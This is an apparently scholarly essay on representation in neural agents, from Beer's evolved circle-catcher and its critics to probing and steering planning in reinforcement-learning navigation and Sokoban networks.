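None of these explanations includes a claim about what a neuron stands for. Beer doubted, for several reasons, that representation was a useful way to describe the interneurons. He did not claim that this disproves representation, because he considers the term too flexible for any one example to refute the idea.

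Beer's most direct argument is that he found nothing in the network that matches our own description of the task, such as activity that stands for circles, corners or the decision whether to approach a circle or avoid a diamond. He found no circle detectors or corner detectors, and the same interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. Although the agent's behaviour depended on the object's width, there was no sign that any combination of interneurons presented the width again inside the network, which is what he takes "re-presentation" to mean.

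He also argues that internal state is enough to explain behaviour that doesn't depend only on the present stimulus. Psychologists introduced representations partly because people respond differently to the same stimulus at different times. But any system whose internal state changes slowly enough can do this. It can also carry out a sequence of actions without outside triggers, or act in advance of an event. Physical systems in general have internal states, and few people would call all of these states representations.

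Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, describe a simpler example from Beer's later work. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, where fixed rules switch cells on and off. Two identical gliders meet different disturbances, which leave them in different states. When both then meet the same disturbance, one survives and the other falls apart. Whether a glider survives a disturbance therefore depends on its past, but it would be strange to say that the glider represents its past.

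Beer also thinks that when the agent mistakenly avoids a circle, it is better to compare the agent to a juggler who throws a ball at the wrong moment than to say that its hidden activity misrepresented the circle as a diamond. The juggler's hands and the balls get out of step, and there is no need to say that the juggler has a false belief about the ball.

The details of the failures support him. The agent avoided circles from some starting positions because its scan was delayed, so the object passed through too much of an avoidance region. In one such trial, the neural activity in the stopping region followed much the same course as in a successful catch, but the agent moved faster and the object left the region before the agent could stop. If the activity had looked like that of a normal diamond trial, it would have been more natural to say that the network mistook the circle for a diamond.

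Beer's last reason is that if every internal state that correlates with something counts as a representation, the theory that minds work by using representations can hardly be wrong. He would rather keep the word "representation" for states that can be identified as standing for the agent's goals or surroundings.

Beer concedes that the object is always in the agent's view, so critics could say that his task isn't representation-hungry. He accepts that there is some truth in this, but replies that the object alone doesn't determine the agent's behaviour, because its effect depends on the agent's changing internal state.

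But the sensors may not convey everything about an object in view. If the same sensor reading can come from a circle in one position or a diamond in another, the interneurons might help to distinguish the two. Marstaller and colleagues' measure, R, would then be above zero. To test whether the agent uses this information, we could copy the interneurons' states from a diamond trial into a circle trial at a moment when the object is in the same position in both. If the agent then avoided the circle, we would still need to check that the copied states carried information about width, rather than about something like how fast the agent had been moving.

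### Would the analysis have found a representation?

In *Making Room for Representation*, a commentary on Beer's study, Bullock (2003) asks whether this kind of analysis could ever find a representation. It may be neutral, and reveal representations in an agent that has them. Or it may describe everything in terms of states and forces, and so leave representations out even when describing an old-fashioned program that manipulates symbols. In that case, their absence from Beer's explanation would be no surprise.

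Bullock also questions Beer's expectation that an agent's representations would correspond fairly directly to the objects and relations in our own description of the task. An agent might instead represent something that matters to its own mechanisms but that we would never have thought of.

An independent study of the same task suggests what this could be. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick used Beer's 1996 description of the experiment to evolve new agents, before Beer had analysed his own agent. These new agents also relied on width. The one Fitzpatrick studied most closely treated a circle 42.4 units wide as a diamond and a diamond 30 units wide as a circle.

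To find out how the agent measured width, he gave one sensor the readings for the opposite shape while the other six received readings for the real one. Only two of the seven sensors had much influence on the choice. With a diamond, the periods when these two sensors were active overlapped, but with a circle there was a gap between them. Fitzpatrick could shift the agent's behaviour from attraction to repulsion by changing the length of the gap. Having the sensors report only whether they detected something, and not how far away it was, made hardly any difference.

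So the feature that mattered to this agent was the time between two sensor signals, which we wouldn't normally mention when describing circles and diamonds. To respond to this interval, the agent must keep some trace of the first signal until the second arrives, either in its neurons or in its movement. An analyst who looked only for detectors of circles and corners would miss this.

Fitzpatrick then looked for the trace. The activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width, as we should expect when every sensor connects to every interneuron. The largest differences between circle and diamond trials came late, when the agent was already close to or far from the object, so they were effects of its choice. He therefore briefly perturbed each interneuron at different times. Three of the five hardly reacted at any time. Perturbing either of the other two could make the agent treat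 the object as the other shape, but only during a short period.

Fitzpatrick admits that activity at this point has some features we expect of a representation, since it correlates with the object and affects what the agent does. But he prefers not to call it one, because it lasts only briefly, its timing can vary with the distance, and a different pair of interneurons takes over when the object starts on the other side.

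These reasons aren't very strong. An activation pattern in an ordinary layered network also lasts only as long as its input, and the change of neurons is what we would expect in a network whose halves are mirror images. A better reason for doubt is that a kick shows only that the agent is easily tipped one way or the other at that moment, not that the activity it disturbs represents width.

Fitzpatrick also mentions that one of his agents had a neuron that went high for diamonds and low for circles, the kind of detector Beer didn't find. He notes that this would not show the agent uses the neuron as a representation. Still, it shows that evolution can produce different solutions to this task. Beer acknowledged that he had not yet compared his agent with others evolved for the same task.

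de Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, accept that Beer's agent has no representations of circles or diamonds, but think that he gives up too much. They ask whether anybody could work out what the agent does from the equations alone. Even Beer has to call it a circle catcher and diamond avoider, and this is a description of the agent as a whole. In their view, we can go on talking about what an agent knows or perceives if we accept that knowledge and perception belong to the agent and its environment together, and not to something inside the agent.

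Their description explains why avoiding a circle is a mistake, since evolution selected the agent for catching circles. But like the verb network's training objective, it doesn't show whether anything inside the network was wrong.

### Mirolli's change to the task

Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, answered Beer with new experiments of the same type. He built simulated agents for simple categorisation tasks and asked whether their internal states represented anything. He counted an internal state as a representation if it stood in for something else.

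In his first experiment, Mirolli found no representations, which agrees with Beer. But he also found that agents with no internal states could perform very well. Since the task doesn't even need memory, we can't learn much from it about whether cognition needs representations. Mirolli then changed the task slightly to make it more representation-hungry, and in this version the agents' internal states did meet his criterion.

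Beer's agent relied on its internal state, although other agents solved the same problem without any. It depended on the lag in its neurons, and performed much worse when they responded faster. But because the problem can be solved without internal state, failing to find representations in one agent is no evidence that agents can do without them in harder tasks.

An invented variation on Beer's task illustrates how a need for memory can create a state that stands in for something. Suppose the object disappears halfway down, and we return the agent to the centre with its motors off. A moment later we switch the motors back on, and the agent has to finish catching or avoiding the invisible object. We move the agent back because otherwise it could start to leave while the diamond was still visible and keep going. Its position would then serve as a memory, as it did for the robot in the dark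 corridor.

Once the object is hidden and the agent is back in the centre, only the agent's internal state can still differ between the two kinds of trial. Suppose one hidden unit is at 0.9 after a circle and at 0.2 after a diamond, the other units are the same in both cases, and the agent stays put if the unit is above 0.5. The unit stands in for the shape of an object that the agent can't see. If we change its activity from 0.9 to 0.2 while the object is hidden, the agent should move away from where the circle is about to land.

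A sceptic could say that Mirolli's criterion is too easy to meet. If an agent has to remember something, whatever it uses to remember will count as standing in for that thing, so the task guarantees the result. Beer had already accepted that agents can have internal states that depend on the past, so the sceptic could add that Mirolli has only renamed some of them.

This is partly right, but the criterion doesn't count every internal state as a representation. No state of the agents in the first experiment met it. The two gliders wouldn't meet it either, because nothing in a glider's state guides it in place of missing information about an earlier disturbance. The state that made one glider fall apart was just damage left by the disturbance.

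The sceptic could also rightly point out that Mirolli changed the task. His result doesn't show that Beer's circle catcher had a representation, and his first experiment suggests that it didn't. But this also limits what Beer can conclude. If whether an agent has representations depends on whether its task needs them, then experiments on an agent that always has the object in view can't show whether remembering or planning needs them. Beer himself was moving on to tasks that involved short-term memory and selective attention.

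A third answer is that the agents in the second experiment are still dynamical systems, and equations like Beer's could explain everything they do. But a complete causal account of a pocket calculator in terms of voltages would not explain why its answers are right, and the same is true of the verb network. Mirolli himself favours reconciling the dynamical approach with the idea of representation.

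The more serious disagreement is over how much a representation should do. A single unit that briefly stores "circle" or "diamond" stands in for something absent, but it has no parts to recombine and may be useful for only one decision. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have considered it anything like a thought. It also falls short of an internal model, which Keijzer thinks is needed to justify the word "representation".

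### Information and dynamics in the same agent

Beer later worked with Paul Williams on an agent that does need to remember something. Two objects of different sizes fall one after the other, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise, so the right response depends on the size of an object that is already gone.

In 2015, Beer and Williams published two analyses of one such agent. In the first, they used information theory to follow information about the objects through the agent until the agent combined it in a decision. In the second, they used dynamical systems theory to explain how the agent's activity and movement led to the same decision. They then proposed a way to relate the two accounts.

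In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, a talk about this work, Beer calls the two theories lenses for studying any system. He thinks we should ask what sort of explanation each one gives and how they fit together, rather than which is the right approach to cognition. He also reports that evolution produced very different solutions to the task. Some hardly depended on the agent's body, while others depended on it heavily. For example, an agent could remember the first object's size by stopping at a different place for each size.

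A small invented agent is enough to see how the accounts connect. Suppose that the first object is 2 or 4 units wide and the second is 1, 3 or 5 units wide, with all six combinations equally likely. The agent should catch the second object in three of these, so before we know either width we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the right action. Knowing the widths reduces this uncertainty:

| What we know | Uncertainty that remains | Information about the right action |
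|---|---|---|
| First width only | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Second width only | 0.33 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Both widths | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The second width is much more informative, because the agent should always catch an object 1 unit wide and always avoid one 5 units wide. The memory of the first width matters only when the second object is 3 units wide. Neither width is always enough, so an agent that never makes a mistake has to combine them.

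Now suppose that the first object leaves a hidden unit with an activity h equal to its width, and that h stays the same until the second object appears. If the second object has a width of w, the activity then changes according to

dh/dt = h − w

until it reaches a lower limit of 0 or an upper limit of 6. The agent catches the object if h reaches 6 and avoids it if h reaches 0. The point where h equals w is a fixed point, but not an attractor, because activity on either side moves away from it. After a first object of width 4 and a second of width 3, h starts above this point and climbs to 6, so the agent catches the second object. If the first object had a width of 2, h would start below it and fall to 0. The second object sets the tipping point, and the memory of the first determines which side of it the activity is on.

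Before the second object arrives, h carries 1 bit about the first width. Once it has reached one of its limits, it carries 1 bit about the right action and only 0.08 bits about the first width. Most of the information about the first width is lost because different starting activities can lead to the same final activity. When the second object is 1 unit wide, for example, the activity climbs to 6 whether it started at 2 or at 4. When the second object is 3 units wide, the paths from 2 and 4 separate, so the agent behaves differently depending on the first object.

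We therefore need both the information account and the dynamical account. By measuring information, we can find out what the activity indicates at each stage and learn that the agent compared the two widths, but not how it did so. The dynamical equation describes how one stage leads to the next, but we could use it to predict every movement of h without realising that the agent was comparing anything.

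To find a tipping point in a real agent, an analyst has to treat the sensor input as constant for a moment, even though it is always changing. Beer and Williams call this a quasistatic approximation. Beer also used it to make the map of velocities in the 2003 study, where he imagined the object fixed at one point after another. The approximation is most accurate when the network settles much faster than its input changes. The circle catcher's network did not settle that fast, so Beer had to study the lag separately.

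In the invented agent, h also passes a strict test of whether it stands in for the first object's width. Suppose we change h from 4 to 2 just before the second object arrives. If h represents that width, the agent should now avoid a second object 3 units wide, which it would otherwise have caught. It should still catch one 1 unit wide and avoid one 5 units wide. A unit that only made the agent more likely to move away would not produce this exact pattern. The equation for h correctly predicts all these results, so a complete dynamical explanation doesn't count against the claim that h represents a width.

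Beer and Williams's agent would need an equivalent test, because analyzing information flow can't by itself show that the agent uses the information.

### What a small agent can explain

Researchers also disagree about how useful these agents are for understanding real minds. Brancazio and Meyer argue that an agent like Beer's can be informative without modelling a particular animal or having a mind itself, because it can show that a behaviour doesn't require something researchers had assumed it did. They say Beer developed the approach in response to Clark and Toribio's claim that cognitive science should concentrate on representation-hungry problems.

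One reason to evolve the networks is that the researcher doesn't design the solution. Someone who builds a network by hand to recognise circles will probably include a circle detector and then find it when analysing the network. Evolution selects networks only for their behaviour, so it can produce solutions that nobody expected, such as avoiding diamonds because they are wide.

Brancazio and Meyer add that the result doesn't automatically apply to animals. If a simulated agent can tell circles from diamonds without representing them, an animal's success at a similar task doesn't prove that the animal has representations. But the animal may still have them, because it uses the same brain for many other tasks. For example, it might need to recognise a shape from different angles, remember where it was and use that memory for more than one purpose. Beer's agent had to do only one thing with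 each object, so there was no selection for a state that would be useful for anything else.

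## Hidden activity in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Beer could trace his agent's behaviour to single connections because its network had only 14 neurons and its task was simple. Many of the agents that researchers now analyse have hundreds or thousands of hidden units and are trained by reinforcement learning rather than evolved. They navigate unfamiliar houses or solve puzzles that one wrong move can make unsolvable. Unlike catching circles, these tasks require memory and foresight.

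### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and sometimes gets a reward, which is a number that the researcher has attached to a good or bad outcome. Training adjusts the network so that its actions bring in more reward over time. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition of the return, the quantity that training tries to increase:

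G(t) = r(t + 1) + γ r(t + 2) + γ² r(t + 3) + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. In the simulated maze, the agent's only reward is 1, for reaching a hidden platform. If γ is 0.9, the return is 0.81 for an agent that reaches the platform on its third step and 0.39 for one that reaches it on its tenth.

Nobody tells the network which action was correct. Many agents, including Liu and Borisyuk's, therefore have two sets of outputs. The policy gives a probability for each action, and the value output estimates the return the agent can expect. Suppose the estimate is 0.4, the agent turns left, and the return is 0.6. Because the return was higher than expected, training makes a left turn more likely in similar situations. If the return were 0.2, training would make a left turn less likely. Back-propagation carries the correction to the hidden units,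 much as it did in networks from 1986.

The agent produces its own training data, so every change to its weights also changes the inputs it learns from next. In agents with both policy and value outputs, the two often share a hidden layer. A probe may then find information in that layer that only the value output uses, although the trained agent chooses its actions from the policy alone.

### Single units and actions

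If a hidden unit worked as a command to push left, its activity should correlate strongly with the agent's actions. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, looked for such correlations in three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. The policy networks had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The researchers removed blocks of neighbouring units and correlated the activity of each remaining unit with the actions over an episode (one run of the task).

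A unit's correlation with the action is a poor guide to what the unit contributes. In the cart-pole swing-up task, networks with weak correlations generally earned more reward than networks with strong ones. Removing units 100 to 119 of the first layer raised the correlations and made the agent fail. Removing units 270 to 289 also made it fail, although the correlations were then unusually weak. In the pendulum task, strong correlations went with high reward.

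The closed loop makes these results even harder to interpret. A damaged agent that never gets the pole upright receives different inputs than an undamaged one does, so the failure could have caused the change in the correlations, rather than the reverse.

Meyes and colleagues also suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. Damage to the first layer mostly harmed the two swing-up tasks, and damage to the second mostly harmed the two tasks with a cart, though some removals increased the reward. But the agents were trained on different tasks, and the differences between them could also come from their random starting weights. Hinton and Shallice's damaged reading networks showed that these alone can produce a selective deficit.

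### Units that resemble place cells and grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track position from speed and turning, and some of its units developed grid-like patterns. They then built the network into an agent trained by reinforcement learning to navigate.

The grid-like units arose without reward, in a part of the network that Banino and colleagues had trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire in one location, and head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces one way. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete found that networks can learn to track position without developing grid-like units. Such units appeared only under particular modelling choices, especially about how the target outputs coded position. The match between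 Zipser's hidden units and neurons in area 7a also depended on the output code.

Liu and Borisyuk's agents learned mainly from reward. Each had 12 lines of sight and only 16 hidden units per layer. The researchers started trained agents from 216 positions, let them follow their own policies, and mapped where each unit was active. Some maps resembled those of place cells or head-direction cells. Agents with more direction-sensitive units took direct routes to the platform more often.

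The agent's habits can affect these maps. The value of a unit's map at point i is

aᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ g(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the unit's activity at step j, N is the number of steps, and g is a weight that shrinks with the distance between the map point xᵢ and the agent's position yⱼ. As printed, the formula divides by N instead of the sum of the weights. A unit with a constant activity of 1 would therefore get its highest values where the agent spent the most time, and would seem to have a preferred place. Liu and Borisyuk call the result a weighted average, so the printed formula may leave out a step.

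Even with a correct average, a unit that responds only to direction can appear to respond to place, because an agent on its way to the platform usually faces east when it is west of the platform. Researchers can separate the two by recording the unit while the agent faces different directions at the same place.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The case for looking for an internal map is stronger when an agent can't do its task without memory. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents' only inputs were the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to where they started, with no vision or touch. They could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. The network that controlled them was a general-purpose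 recurrent network with nothing map-like in its design.

In houses not used in training, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. They scored 62.9% on a measure that combines success with how direct the route was, compared with 83.0% for an agent that could see depth. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

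To test the role of memory, Wijmans and colleagues let the network use only its last k observations. With k = 1 it almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, a span in which the agent travelled 89 metres on average. Cutting off earlier observations makes the network start from a blank memory in the middle of an episode, which never happens in training and could itself hurt performance. But agents trained with a limit of 256 steps also performed worse than the unrestricted agents, so the long memory seems to matter.

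The agents spent most of their time close to walls, although they had no sensor for walls or collisions. A linear probe on the hidden activity detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and a probe using only ten of the 3,072 activity values reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, which is the right comparison only if collisions made up half of the test data. The agent can detect a collision from how little its position changes when it tries to move forward. Testing a probe on the last two observations would show how much the network's processing contributed to the accuracy.

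In the most interesting experiment, the researchers let one blind agent travel from a starting point to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which had to make the same journey or the reverse one. In both directions, the second agent did much better than it would have without the copied memory. It usually left out the detours that the first agent had made around obstacles.

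Transplanting one agent's memory into another goes further than decoding, because the second agent then has to act with the changed hidden activity. The memory gives it information about walls it has not yet touched. Since the transplant works in both directions, the memory is unlikely to be just a list of movements, but it could still be a route rather than a map. Wijmans and colleagues report that the agents forget excursions, which would explain the shortcuts even if the agents knew nothing about the rest of the house. They also decoded surprisingly detailed plans of the free floor space from the memory, which is better evidence for a map, but shows only what the memory contains.

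### Playing the same walk to every network

Skilled agents rarely collide with anything or revisit places, so recordings of them contain few examples of either for training a probe. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by recording people who steered through simulated rooms and made some deliberate mistakes. They then gave every network the same recorded walks as input.

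Researchers tested agents that had to find a named object and agents that had to reach given coordinates. They used the activity of the 512 units in each recurrent layer to predict facts such as the distance to the target, which nearby places the agent could reach, and whether it had been there before. The predictors were collections of decision trees, which can combine hidden units in ways that a linear probe can't. A second method estimated how much each unit contributed to a prediction.

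Dwivedi and colleagues compared the trained agents with networks whose recurrent layers were untrained. Some of these networks kept a visual part already trained on photographs. All the networks received identical inputs, so a trained agent could not gain an advantage from where it chose to walk.

However, a person controlled these walks, not the networks. At many steps, the person probably did something the agent would not have done. Activity that prepares the agent's next move will then not match the movement that follows, so a probe may underestimate that activity.

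The agents that searched for objects encoded reachable places and where they had already been. About 50 of their hidden units carried most of the information about the target, compared with five in the agents that travelled to coordinates. But the second group received the target's distance and direction as inputs at every step, so their hidden units could simply be copying a sensor, like the camera in Marstaller and colleagues' example.

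One unit's activity predicted whether the target object was visible. In the two cases that Dwivedi and colleagues illustrate, its activity was negative when the object was about three metres straight ahead and positive when it was about one metre away. A better label might therefore be "close enough to stop", since the agent succeeds only within one metre of the object. Removing 10% of the units did not affect performance, but masking certain units changed behaviour dramatically.

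### Looking for a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The whole board is always in view, but the player has to consider moves that have not happened yet, which makes the task representation-hungry in Clark and Toribio's sense.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a recurrent network that plays the game well after training on reward alone. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Each of its three hidden layers is a grid that matches the board, with 32 hidden units for every square and the same weights at every square. The layers go through three updates, called ticks, before each move. Such agents solve more levels when made to wait a few steps before the first move, which suggested that they were planning.

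Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan in the hidden activity. They guessed that the network might code it square by square and trained linear probes to answer two questions about each square of the board:

- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if ever?
- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if ever?

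The correct answers for the probes depend on what the agent later does, so the training data had to come from the agent's own games. Bush and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes for training and another 1,000 for testing. A probe that read only the 32 units at the square had 160 weights, too few to memorise many boards.

They trained matching probes on the raw observation to find out how much a probe could work out for itself. These are the scores for the second hidden layer, averaged over the five possible answers (four directions and "never"). The measure, called F1, penalises both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect:

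| Probe's task | Probe's input | Hidden activity | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent's steps | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The comparison favours the hidden activity because the hidden units for a square also receive information from elsewhere on the board, while the observation of that square shows only whether it contains a wall, box, target or player. An untrained network of the same design would be a stricter control, because its units receive that information too.

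Bush and colleagues also probed the agent at intervals during training and found that most of the improvement in probe scores came early. Part of this rise could reflect the agent's behaviour, because a beginner's erratic moves are hard to predict from any hidden activity. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer contains less information about the board.

The network codes which way a box should leave a square, but not when. It doesn't seem to store a list of future moves, such as "left, left, up, right", in a form that a linear probe can read. The researchers trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation.

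### Holding the agent still

Hidden activity could predict the agent's future simply because it causes each next move, like the unit that turned the robot left. If the activity is a plan, it should exist well before the moves it describes, and it should change when the puzzle changes, even when the agent isn't moving.

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 ticks with an unchanging board. The agent's actions could not change its inputs during this time, but the plan that the probes decoded still became more accurate from tick to tick. The improvement therefore came from processing inside the network and not from new inputs.

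In another set of levels, an obvious first push would block a corridor that the agent needed to enter. With the shortest corridors, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting, but with the longest it had to wait three extra steps to solve that many. In the examples shown, the plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor until it reached the entrance, and then the planned first push changed.

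In other examples, the researchers altered the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network changed its plan to go round it, but when they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it sometimes kept the old plan. The network even formed plans on boards without the player, although it sometimes lost them after many steps.

### Changing the plan while the agent plays

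Bush and colleagues changed the plan by adding the probe's weights to the network's activity. A probe for "left" computes a weighted sum of the activity of the 32 units at a square, so adding its weights to that activity raises the probe's output for "left" there. If the network uses the same direction in activation space, the agent should act on the altered plan.

They tested this in levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent, or the box, had moved. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random weights of similar size for comparison:

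| Layer | Agent's path changed | Random weights | Box's route changed | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This test is demanding because the agent had to carry out a whole alternative solution in the closed loop. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probe afterwards decoded a connected plan along the long route, although they had altered only the first square of that route. Random weights also succeeded fairly often, probably because any disturbance can push an agent off one of two routes. The relevant figure is therefore the difference between the columns.

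Much of the intervention's effect on the agent's path depended on marking the short route as "never". Without that marking, the intervention's success rate fell sharply for the agent's path and less for the box's route. A sceptic could say that the researchers had mostly closed off some squares.

Bush and colleagues found better evidence in 200 levels with a corridor that the agent normally blocked. Without extra waiting time, the agent solved none of them. It solved some when they added to its hidden activity a representation of either the direction in which it should enter the corridor or the direction in which it should push the nearby box out of the way. Random damage is unlikely to produce the correct solution to a puzzle, so the improvement is good evidence that the altered activity works as a plan. But the result depended on the layer, and in the second layer, changing the box's direction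 alone did no better than adding random weights.

### Harder levels and weaker effects

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on standard difficult levels instead of specially built ones. They changed the hidden activity h only as far as necessary to bring the probe's total up to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

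Here p is the list of the probe's weights. For example, if p is (2, −1) and α is 6, the pattern (1, 1) has a total of 1 and becomes (3, 0), which has a total of 6. The pattern (3, 0) stays the same, whereas adding p to it would raise its total to 11.

The probe for the movement of boxes had an F1 score of 86.4%, and changing the activity along its directions altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The probe for the agent's own movement had an F1 score of 72.3%, but changing the activity along its directions worked in only 7.1% of cases. This is a clear example of a probe that predicts well but whose directions have little effect on behaviour.

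Taufeeque and colleagues think some of the box interventions failed because the agent avoids pushes that would make the puzzle unsolvable. They therefore tried all three alternative directions for each move and counted a success if any worked. This raised the scores to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. But three independent attempts at the original rates would give 87% and 20%, so the higher scores alone are not evidence for their explanation.

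The 7.1% seems to conflict with the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues achieved for the agent's path. The choice of levels may explain the difference. A later study of the same kind of network found that the agent's planned path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues built levels for this test in which the agent had to walk to another part of the board before it could push anything.

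The closed loop also limits how long an intervention lasts. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing the agent towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Their success rate therefore measures control over the next action rather than over an entire solution, which Bush and colleagues tested.

The 2024 study also connected behaviour to hidden activity in another way. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles the plan was worse than at matched moments elsewhere, with an F1 of 51% compared with 68%, and it then improved faster per step. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with waiting steps of the same length, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps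 in 60% or more of the levels. The circling does nothing useful on the board, but it gives the network more ticks to improve its plan.

### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe can give weight to hidden units that merely correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected each hidden unit by hand. Because the weights are the same for every square, each of the 32 units in a layer has a copy at every square, and the set of copies is called a channel. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels across the three layers as "path channels". If a path channel for "right" is active at a square, a box or the agent will leave that square to the right.

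Some of these channels held moves for the near future and others held later moves. When two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel held the first move while a long-term channel held the second. After the first box passed, the second move appeared in the short-term channel too.

To test whether the agent relies on this stored plan, the researchers erased the earlier activity of the path channels at each step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This avoids some of the unnatural states that ordinary lesions create. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased. The network depends on keeping its plan from one move to the next, even though the board is fully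 visible.

They then edited the channels and measured how often the agent took a different chosen action:

| Activity changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe (2024 study) | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe (2024 study) | 20.7% |

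The scores for the next-action channels are impressive but are weak evidence of planning, because these channels are only a short step from the output. Comparing channels with probes for the same content is more useful. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one. This is convincing for the agent's movement, but for boxes the difference between channels and probes is within the margins of error, so the box probe seems to have found much the same representation as the channels.

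The researchers left 21 channels unlabeled and did most of their analysis on one trained network. They report that the main results also hold in four others.

### How the network builds its plan

Once Taufeeque and colleagues had identified the channels, they could read the weights between them. Some weights spread activity in the "right" channel one square further right, starting from a box, and others spread it backwards from a target. In a simplified case with a box on the first square of a row and a target on the fifth, the channel might start active at squares 1 and 4. One update later it would also be active at squares 2 and 3, completing the route.

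Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights carry this negative activity back along a blocked route, which removes the route's last few steps and lets another route replace it. If two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions inhibit each other at the box's square until only one stays active. Removing the connections responsible for this inhibition left both routes active, as the researchers had predicted.

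These weights contain some knowledge of how the game works, since they link each push to the square where the box will end up. Multiplying them by 1.4 helped the network keep longer routes stable and let it solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Researchers still disagree about whether this amounts to search, meaning generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. Bush and colleagues describe a search forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't explicitly search, because they could not find activity that represented the value of each plan. In 2025, they found competing routes and a way of choosing between them, and likened the strength of activity in the path channels to a value.

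Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so shorter routes earn more, but activity in the path channels does not get weaker as a route gets longer. The agent normally prefers short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Just as Beer's agent responded to width without re-representing it in its interneurons, this agent favours short routes although its path channels do not code length. The hidden activity does encode the route itself, and the agent follows it.

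Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning. This label depends on interpreting the path channels as a kind of value function, which is more doubtful than the claim that they hold a plan.

Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network without recurrent connections that plays Sokoban and in a recurrent agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. In Sokoban, the hidden layers have the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square. An agent whose hidden units have no such layout may plan just as well, but its plan would be much harder to find.
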